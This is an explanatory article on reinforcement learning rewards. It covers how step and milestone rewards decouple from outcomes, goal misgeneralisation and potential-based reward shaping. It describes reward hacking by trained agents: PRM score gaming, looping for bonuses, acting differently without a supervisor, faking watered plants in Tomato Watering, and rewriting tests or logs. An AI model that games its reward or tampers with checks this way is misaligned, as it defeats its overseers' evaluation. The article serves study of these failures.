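# How step and milestone rewards come apart from the final outcome

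## Step rewards, outcomes and what it means for them to come apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. The agent tries different actions without being shown the correct one, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour that receives higher rewards more frequent. Researchers built programs that play backgammon and Go this way, and in the 2020s the method became a standard way to teach language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and operate websites.

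In these tasks, designers usually most trust a reward for the final outcome, such as matching the known answer or completing an order. But an agent early in training seldom gets that far, and it can't learn if it never receives a reward. Designers therefore often reward intermediate steps as well, which can speed up learning but can also produce an agent that performs the steps without delivering the result.

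### Policies, returns and the problem of credit

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action or step. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose an agent files an expense claim on a company website. Each click or typed entry is a step, and the complete claim takes forty steps, ending with pressing "Submit". For a language model solving an algebra problem, a step is usually a line or paragraph of the reasoning.

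The *return* is the total reward that a trajectory earns, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 forty steps away counts as about 0.67. Language-model training often uses a γ of 1, which removes the discount (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

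An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. Researchers call it a *verifiable reward* when a rule or program computes it, for instance by matching an answer against a known one. Outcome rewards are sparse. The expense agent, for example, gets no reward for thirty-nine steps and then gets either 1 or 0. This leaves the problem of *credit assignment*, which *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes, in Marvin Minsky's terms, as dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

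The problem grows with the length of the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, reports that language-model agents now run for 10 to more than 100 turns; one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, a single score for the whole attempt penalises the dozens of correct actions that followed as heavily as the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, also describes outcome-only feedback as becoming sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

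### Learning from a group of attempts

One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), learns by comparing attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The policy produces a group of answers to one question, 64 in the original experiments, and a grader scores each. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

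Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Other terms in the formula keep each update small and the policy close to a reference model. The method compares each answer's reward with the group average, so it doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one gets roughly −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

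The second case is the normal one in long tasks. If the expense agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the claim, it completes all forty steps correctly in only about 1.5% of attempts. About 89% of groups of eight attempts then contain no success. In those groups, an attempt with thirty-nine correct steps and a mistake at the last scores the same as one that goes wrong at the first step, even though the agent could learn from the correct steps.

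### Paying for steps

A *step reward* is a reward for a single intermediate step, such as a sticker that a piano teacher gives a pupil for each bar played cleanly. A *milestone reward* is given when the agent reaches a named subgoal of a longer task, as when a homeowner pays a builder once the foundations are in and again when the roof is on. Designers can also use a potential function, which assigns a number to each situation, and reward the agent for increases in that number.

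A program can check whether a web page has loaded, but it can rarely check whether one step of an argument follows from the previous one. For reasoning, trainers therefore often use a *process reward model* (PRM), which learns from marked solutions to score each step of new ones.

Feedback from a process reward model (PRM) can work better than outcome reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on rewards from a PRM that had itself been trained without an answer key. The model averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same model trained on known answers. The reward that produced the higher score was the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which it gave after judging every step. The result is therefore better evidence for judging solutions step by step than for rewarding each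 step.

### The definition of decoupling

*Decoupling* occurs when training makes the policy earn step rewards in ways that do not raise its chance of the final outcome. Write S(π) for the step reward that a policy π earns on average per trajectory, and P(π) for its probability of reaching the outcome. Between an earlier policy π₀ and a later policy π₁, decoupling requires that

S(π₁) > S(π₀) while P(π₁) ≤ P(π₀),

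and that the policy has achieved the gain in S by finding ways to earn the one without the other.

The definition describes a change over training, so a single trajectory with thirty-nine good steps and a failed fortieth is an unfinished attempt, not decoupling. Applying the definition also requires measuring P independently of the step reward, because a chart of step reward alone looks the same in a healthy run and a decoupled one.

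In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. The PRM scores climbed above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy alone would mean little, because AIME problems are hard for a model this small. The result counts as decoupling because the PRM scores rose almost to their maximum without a matching gain in correct answers.

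The outcome can also get worse. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and gave it a process reward for resembling human critiques. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critiques and its responses became very long. The process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined.

### Four sources of the gap

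Four different faults can produce this pair of curves, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

The reward may rank a wrong policy first. If the expense agent earns a point whenever it attaches a receipt, and the form also lets it remove receipts, an agent that attaches and removes the same receipt all day will earn more points than one that attaches it once and submits the claim. More training or a better algorithm makes this worse, because the policy with the highest return is the wrong one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a handful of processors, reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. The reward credited certain behaviours whether or not the answer was correct.

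In other cases the individual scores are reasonable, but the algorithm combines them badly. Cheng and colleagues added up PRM scores over the steps of a solution, which is the usual way to compute a return. In the example they analyse, the PRM correctly gave negative scores to the faulty steps. But the sum made the opening "thinking" steps more likely as well as making the faulty solution steps less likely, and the model learned to output thinking steps without solving the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that wrote one correct step, received a high score and stopped. Adding a verifiable reward for the answer did not reliably improve final performance or delay this behaviour. A bad total is still a case of the reward favouring a wrong policy, and I treat it separately only because trainers can fix it by changing how the scores are combined, without changing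 the scores themselves.

A grader can also mistake bad steps for good ones. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the reward gain in their experiments to stylistic shortcuts. They tested two families of PRM. Training against one encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against the other encouraged text that avoided errors by containing almost nothing. Changing how rewards are calculated from the step scores can't fully fix this, because the scores themselves are wrong.

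Finally, learning can stall even when the reward is sound. Suppose submitting the claim earns far more reward than all the earlier steps combined, so the best policy submits it. The agent soon learns to log in and fill in the form, since each step earns a small reward. If all eight attempts in a group now fill in the form but none submits it, they all earn the same total reward. GRPO then computes an advantage of zero for each attempt, so the policy doesn't change.

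### Failures that resemble decoupling

In decoupling, the outcome measurement still works, so anyone who checks it can see that the agent is failing. If a policy exploits errors in the final checker, the outcome reward rises too and no longer gives that warning. Cheng and colleagues also met this problem when their verifier wrongly passed long, highly repetitive responses, which made training collapse within five update steps.

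Reaching a right answer by invalid reasoning is the reverse of decoupling, since the outcome is right but the steps are bad. Confusingly, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "process-outcome decoupling" for this reverse case. Their survey puts reward tampering in a separate class, in which an agent rewrites the tests or interferes with the logs that its overseers rely on. The expense agent would be tampering if it edited the file that counts its receipts, but in the attach-and-remove example it leaves that file alone and earns every point by the rules.

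Plain inability is harder to tell apart from decoupling. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for subtasks of long computer tasks. In July 2026 the best of 17 models passed 28.3% of the tasks, the average was 6.4%, and agents often ran out of time after partial progress. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) found that getting stuck midway accounted for 42–49% of failures on web tasks. Neither result shows decoupling, because partial progress on a test doesn't show whether step rewards taught the agent to stop there.

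Stalled learning is the case most similar to inability, and the boundary between them is not sharp. One reasonable test is whether the agent can perform the missing step. An agent that presses "Submit" when started on the last page has the skill but has stalled before the point where it would use it. If the agent fails from every starting point, it cannot do the task yet.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

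A well-known experiment does not fit the definition neatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a maze that contains keys and chests. An agent picks up a key by touching it, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so there was a chest for every key. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

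In the test mazes, the agents detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This gained them nothing and, with discounting, lowered their return. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed its inventory.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a changed environment, the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective, and it earns little of the reward it was trained on. Their formal definition compares the probability of a trajectory τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, p_agt(τ), with its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

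The researchers checked their definition of goal-directedness in a simple grid world. A policy that walked competently to the wrong square received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got lost when its starting point moved received about 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the researchers inferred the maze agents' goal from their behaviour, and they acknowledge that other objectives might explain that behaviour.

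By the definition above, the experiment is not a case of decoupling. The agents received no reward for collecting keys, so there was no step reward that could rise. During training, collecting keys did lead to more open chests, and the problem appeared only when the mazes changed. The agents also scored badly on the rewards they received, whereas a decoupled policy scores well on them. Langosco and colleagues use the same distinction to separate goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward.

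A small change would make the maze a true example of decoupling. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a proxy goal that rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the proxy does little harm: it favours collecting keys earlier than is ideal, but still favours opening the chests eventually. With 10 keys and 3 chests, maximising the proxy usually means long detours for keys that delay opening the chests. An agent trained on this proxy in key-rich mazes, under a tight time limit, could learn to collect more keys without opening more chests, because the proxy ranks a wrong policy first.

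The original agents came to pursue keys without being rewarded for collecting them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because keys were less sparse than open chests but still correlated with them in training. The same properties make a step attractive for designers to reward, so an agent can come to pursue steps for their own sake even when only the outcome is rewarded.

More varied training seems to help. In the game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the right-hand end of the level because the coin was always there. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. However, this evidence comes from CoinRun and a related game about finding cheese in a maze, not from the keys-and-chests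 game.

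## Progress bonuses and potential-based reward shaping

A *shaping reward* is extra reward that designers add to a task's own reward to speed up learning. The term comes from psychology, where B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it, because the rat might have taken far too long to find the lever by chance. For a software agent, the equivalent is often a fixed bonus for each action that usually brings it closer to the goal. With such a bonus, the agent can sometimes earn more reward by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing the task. In 1999 three researchers proved that one form of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, under conditions that later work made explicit.

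### Bonuses that changed the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

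Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the end of the row gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives a total of 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip therefore adds 1, so an agent that keeps going back and forth will eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

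Bonuses for useful events can cause the same problem. In the 1990s, the designers of a simulated soccer robot rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

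More training does not help. In a 2015 experiment, for example, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*) placed an agent in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid, with the only task reward in the opposite corner. They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 100 attempts, the agent got worse at reaching the goal because it had found a cycle that earned the bonus repeatedly.

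### The boat race and its 2026 rerun

AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a small version of the CoastRunners problem called Boat Race. The agent moves around a circular track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction, but it can also collect this reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile. The agent trains on this *observed reward*, while a separate *hidden reward* measures whether it is completing laps.

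Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the suite into text for language models. They tested four models on all nine gridworlds without training them on the task, then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds, including Boat Race. The prompts described the grid and the possible actions but usually not the goal. Each attempt in the first test lasted at most 50 steps.

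| Agent in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after reinforcement learning | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps although nobody had told it to. GPT-5-mini made some progress, but in one attempt it spent the last 14 steps or so moving between two cells, even after its reasoning had noted the oscillation. Reinforcement learning then produced the same loop in models of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models had scored near the minimum on both measures, so the gap came from the training. (The 14-billion-parameter run ended before it had fully converged.)

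The model that drove laps earned 24.1, slightly more than the roughly 22 that the trained models earned by oscillating, so the reward did not favour oscillating, but it did not penalise it either. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the oscillation to insufficient exploration, because the models understood the grid well enough to find the nearest reward immediately and their attempts never included a full lap for GRPO to reinforce. This makes Boat Race closer to stalled learning than to the circling bicycle, where the bonus made the wrong policy the best one.

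In the other three training environments, the results depended on whether the easy reward led to the goal. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Island Navigation, most models learned to walk into the water. Each step reduced the reward by 1 and drowning ended the attempt, so drowning quickly lost less reward than a long, unsuccessful search. One run of the largest model found the goal. Distributional Shift has no separate hidden reward, and training worked at every model size.

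Çağatan and Zhao report only the models' performance without training for the remaining five gridworlds. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4, which fits a strategy of making the plants look watered. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on Safe Interruptibility by accident, because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect. Sokoban showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden rewards, and the models did well on Friend and Foe and on Whisky Gold.

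The researchers also tried several remedies. Giving separate credit to each step changed nothing in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation, and a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. A bonus for more random output either had no effect on the bad strategies or made training collapse.

### How large a bonus has to be

A small example shows exactly when looping becomes better than finishing. Suppose an agent is at a waypoint, W, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can finish the task immediately for a reward of 1, or step back and re-enter W for a bonus of 0.3.

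Stepping back earns nothing and the bonus comes one step later, so the first round trip is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Each round trip takes two steps, so the next one counts for 0.9² = 0.81 times as much. An agent that loops for ever earns

0.27 + 0.81 × 0.27 + 0.81² × 0.27 + … = 0.27 / 0.19 ≈ 1.42,

which beats the 1 it would get for finishing. The threshold is a bonus of about 0.21. Below that, finishing is still the best choice.

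The threshold falls quickly as the discount factor rises. At 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.02 is enough to make looping better, and with no discounting, any positive bonus is enough if the agent has enough time. Long tasks are especially vulnerable because they need a discount factor close to 1. With a lower one, the final reward counts for almost nothing at the start.

### Paying for changes in potential

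Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their solution charges the agent for leaving a good position as well as paying it for arriving. Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s, meaning the agent's situation at one moment. When the agent moves from s to another state s′, it receives the shaping reward

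F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the waypoint example, let Φ be 0.3 at W and zero everywhere else. Finishing from W then gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Stepping back gives −0.3, and re-entering W gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or 0.243 after discounting. Each round trip therefore adds up to −0.057, and looping forever adds up to −0.057 / 0.19 = −0.3. Finishing is better by 1, as it was before the designer added any bonus.

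The theorem generalises this result to any task. If F has the potential-based form, adding it to the task's reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a trajectory. For three steps, with discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For a trajectory of N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task does end, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of policies and the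 size of the gaps between them.

Designers can put milestones into this form. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 paper in which an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. Each new flag raises the potential by t/5. The state includes the number of flags collected, so the agent can't earn the increase again by walking over the same flag.

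However, if the potential depends only on the boat's position, a full lap of the Boat Race track earns no net shaping reward (without discounting), because the boat ends where it started. The designer would need a separate task reward for laps, and shaping could then help the agent find that reward.

### What the other half of the theorem means

The theorem also has a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, then there is at least one task, with its own transitions and reward, in which no policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it. The same shaping reward may still leave the optimal policies of other tasks unchanged.

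For example, a bonus of 0.2 for re-entering W isn't potential-based, but looping is then worth only about 0.95, so finishing for 1 is still best. If the designer lowers the reward for finishing to 0.9 and changes nothing else, looping becomes the better choice. The designer has to know the other numbers in the task to tell whether this bonus is safe, but doesn't need them to know that a potential-based bonus is.

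The converse therefore depends on not fixing the task's transitions in advance. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* explicitly assume that the transitions can be chosen arbitrarily, and Harutyunyan and colleagues limit the claim to cases where the designer knows nothing about them. According to a second set of notes, *Reward Shaping*, the original proof relied on an assumption about the transitions that Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) weakened in *Calculus on MDPs*.

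### Zero potential at the end

After the cancellation, the only remaining term that depends on the agent's actions is the potential of the state where the trajectory stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term changes the best choice. An agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first choice yields 100 + 10γ and the second yields 1,000γ, so the second is better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

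The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. Suppose the expense agent's potential is the share of the form it has filled in, and the trainer ends each attempt after forty steps. An agent that runs out of time with 90% of the form complete would otherwise keep a reward of 0.9 for a claim it never submitted, but setting the final potential to zero removes that reward on the last step. The same state keeps its usual potential in any attempt that continues past it.

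Grześ had earlier proposed a simpler fix, which was to set the last shaping reward to zero. This fails because the agent's total reward still includes the potential of the second-to-last state. Trainers who reward a reasoning model for differences between successive PRM scores have the same problem, because the final score stays in the total unless they remove it.

### The right discount factor

The discount factor in the shaping reward must match the one the learner uses, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states. If the designer gives a discounting agent the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials no longer cancel exactly, and a fraction (1 − γ) of Φ(s′) remains each time the agent arrives in a state s′.

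In the waypoint example, if W has a potential of 3 and γ stays at 0.9, the remainder is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for each return to W, the same bonus that caused the original problem. Finishing is now worth 1 − 3 = −2 and looping is worth about −1.58, so looping is again the better choice. If the learner doesn't discount, the plain difference is the correct form. MiRA, a milestone method for web agents, gives an undiscounted difference of this kind as a reward.

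### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumed a fixed potential, but designers often want to improve their estimate of progress as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that they can. As Harutyunyan and colleagues restate the result, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The charge for leaving a state must use the potential that the state had on arrival, even if the trainer has updated the function since then.

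Without this rule, the agent can keep shaping reward that it should lose when it leaves a state. If the potential of W is 0.3 when the agent arrives and the trainer lowers it to zero before the agent leaves, the agent gains 0.27 for entering and loses nothing for leaving. If this happens on every visit, the shaping reward again acts as a bonus for visiting W.

### Advice about actions

Sometimes a designer knows which actions are good but not which states are. Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method to such cases in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action as well: F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). But the amount subtracted then differs between actions in the same state, so it can change which action looks best.

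A *Q-value* is the return an agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. At W, with no bonus, finishing has a Q-value of 1, and stepping back has a Q-value of 0.81 if the agent then returns and finishes. Suppose the designer recommends finishing by giving it a potential of 0.3, and gives stepping back a potential of zero. After training, the shaped Q-values are 0.7 for finishing and 0.81 for stepping back, so an agent that picks the larger one steps back, against the designer's advice. To avoid this, the agent has to add each action's potential back to its shaped Q-value before choosing.

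Expressing advice as a potential is also awkward. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the difference without discounting is zero, so the advice adds no reward. To let designers specify any bonus, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second value function on the negative of that bonus and used its changing estimates as the potential. The resulting shaping reward converges, on average, to the specified bonus. They argued that only the function's initial values could distort the agent's choices, so starting it at zero would leave the best policy unchanged.

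*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2020) identified the mistake. The distortion at any point in training equals the function's current value, so starting the function at zero does not remove it. In hindsight, the claim could not have been true, because an agent that ends up receiving an arbitrary bonus in full faces the same incentives as one that received the bonus directly.

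In a test on a four-square grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, the 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. A corrected version, which adds the current potential back before each choice, found the best route, but it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice was good.

Their alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the task and the value of the advice separately, and adds the two when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero, so the agent ends up choosing actions by the task value alone. PIES recovered from bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, it sped up learning on that grid, on the 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers tuned the rate of decline to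 the quality of the advice, fading out bad advice over 5 attempts on the small grid and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't set the rate this way.

PIES also performed poorly in a harder test. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. That bonus can distort behaviour too. Agents in this game tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". PIES did no better than the plain exploration bonus, and neither did two potential-based methods, one of which gives the agent its bonuses during the game and takes them all back on the last step.

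Forbes and colleagues therefore gave up the requirement that shaping rewards cancel. Their method, ADOPS, checks that every action that is optimal for the task stays optimal and that every other action stays worse. It changes the exploration bonus only where one of these conditions would fail. ADOPS beat the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. It also covers shaping rewards that no potential function can produce, which is consistent with the 1999 converse because ADOPS uses information about the particular task. The ideal form of ADOPS needs the true optimal values, but in practice the agent has only its own estimates of them, so I would treat the guarantee as weaker than the one for a fixed potential.

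### Why a reward that cancels can still help

A reward that always adds up to the same total can still help an agent learn. Many learning algorithms update after each step, so the timing of a reward matters as well as the total.

The best potential equals the optimal value of each state. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best action then earns an expected reward of exactly zero and every other action earns less. The optimal value is 1 at W and 0.9 one step back. Finishing from W earns 1 − 1 = 0, while stepping back earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so the agent can recognise the mistake immediately.

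The objection is correct for algorithms that use only an attempt's total reward, such as basic GRPO. If there is no discounting and the final potential is zero, every attempt at the same problem has the same shaping total, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group average removes it. Potential-based shaping can help a language model only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explains what shaping does for a step-by-step learner. Consider two agents that learn Q-values from the same sequence of experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state. After a move with task reward r, an agent corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

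r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this error for the first agent, and the initial values of s′ and s add the same amount for the second. Both agents therefore make identical corrections throughout training. In any state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action, so if they choose actions by comparing Q-values, as nearly all such agents do, they also behave identically.

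A potential is thus a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. For an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, Wiewiora recommends using this guess as the initial Q-values. This is harder with a neural network, because its initial values can't be set state by state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence between shaping and initialization unrealistically strict, since the two agents must see the same samples. The equivalence also does not extend to potentials that change during training.

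### When shaping slows learning down

Wiewiora points out that if an agent's initial Q-values are too low, the time it needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

Reward shaping can fail even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. Starting from 0, the agent learned quickly but took a long time to become stable. Starting from 1 or from −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With the optimal potential, the best action earns a shaped reward of 0. If the Q-values start at 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all. If they start at −1, whatever action the agent tries first turns out better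 than its estimate, so the agent repeats it.

One remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts the reward for every step before the last to match the initial Q-values. But the potential must still be zero at the end of an attempt, so depending on the sign of the constant, the agent may at first hurry towards any ending or avoid all of them, including the goal.

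The size of the potential matters for the same reason. If W had a potential of 5, finishing would earn 1 − 5 = −4. Finishing would still be the best choice, because looping would be worth −5, but the agent would receive a large penalty the first time it finished. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping the potential below the reward for the goal when the initial Q-values are zero.

Discounting can also make the shaping reward for real progress negative. Suppose the expense agent's potential is the share of its forty steps that it has completed, and γ is 0.9. After ten steps the potential is 10/40. The eleventh correct step earns 0.9 × 11/40 − 10/40 = −0.0025, and later steps earn even less. Standing still would earn less than a correct step, so the ranking of actions is still right, but an agent that starts with Q-values of zero will at first learn negative values for these correct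 steps.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies these rules to a potential that no human had to design. A small vision-language model picks which of two images from a robot task is closer to the goal, and a second network learns a score from these choices. The method keeps the score between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and sets it to zero at the end of each attempt. Whenever the scoring network changes, the trainer recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored experiences so that they all use the same version.

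They report faster learning on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen. They also argue that wrong choices by the vision-language model make learning less efficient but don't change the best policy. This is an advantage over using the same score directly as a reward, where the robot could learn to exploit a systematic error.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about how policies rank by the return they would earn, and it does not determine which policy a training run will reach. With a correct potential, the discounted shaping rewards in every trajectory from s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀). The total step reward therefore can't rise during training, so decoupling as defined earlier can't occur. But the probability of success may not rise either, because learning can still stall before a step the agent never tries.

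Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the task's own reward. If that reward gives points for each receipt attached, adding a potential doesn't change how much an agent gains by repeatedly attaching and removing a receipt.

In practice, trainers often process rewards before the agent learns from them, and this can undo the cancellation. Suppose a trainer replaces all negative rewards with zero in the waypoint example, where W has a potential of 0.3. Stepping back from W now earns zero, re-entering it still earns 0.27, and finishing still earns 0.7. Looping is worth 0.9 × 0.27 / 0.19, or about 1.28, so the agent should again loop rather than finish, even though the designer chose a valid potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantees still hold under reward normalisation, stored experience and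 learned value estimates. It describes as unresolved how quickly a shaping reward can change before the learner becomes unstable.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a humanoid robot, notes that earlier studies of learning speed mostly used grid worlds and other low-dimensional systems. The algebra holds at any scale, but the speed-ups measured in grid worlds may not carry over to a web agent or a reasoning model.

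## Process supervision and outcome supervision compared

Potential-based shaping requires a designer to assign a number to every state. Trainers of reasoning models more often ask a grader whether each step is correct. *Process supervision* is training feedback on each step, and *outcome supervision* is feedback on the final result alone. Supporters of process supervision argue that it produces better answers and is safer. Experiments support the claim about better answers, but the safety claim rests mostly on argument.

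### What the grader sees and what earns the reward

The terms "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" cover both what the grader looks at and what the policy is rewarded for, which are separate choices. In the ScalePRM experiments, the PRM read every step of a solution but gave only one score at the end. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) can do the reverse. It is trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer, but it can still give a score after every step.

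In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared several combinations of the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured a 70-billion-parameter model's final-answer error rate and its *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution.

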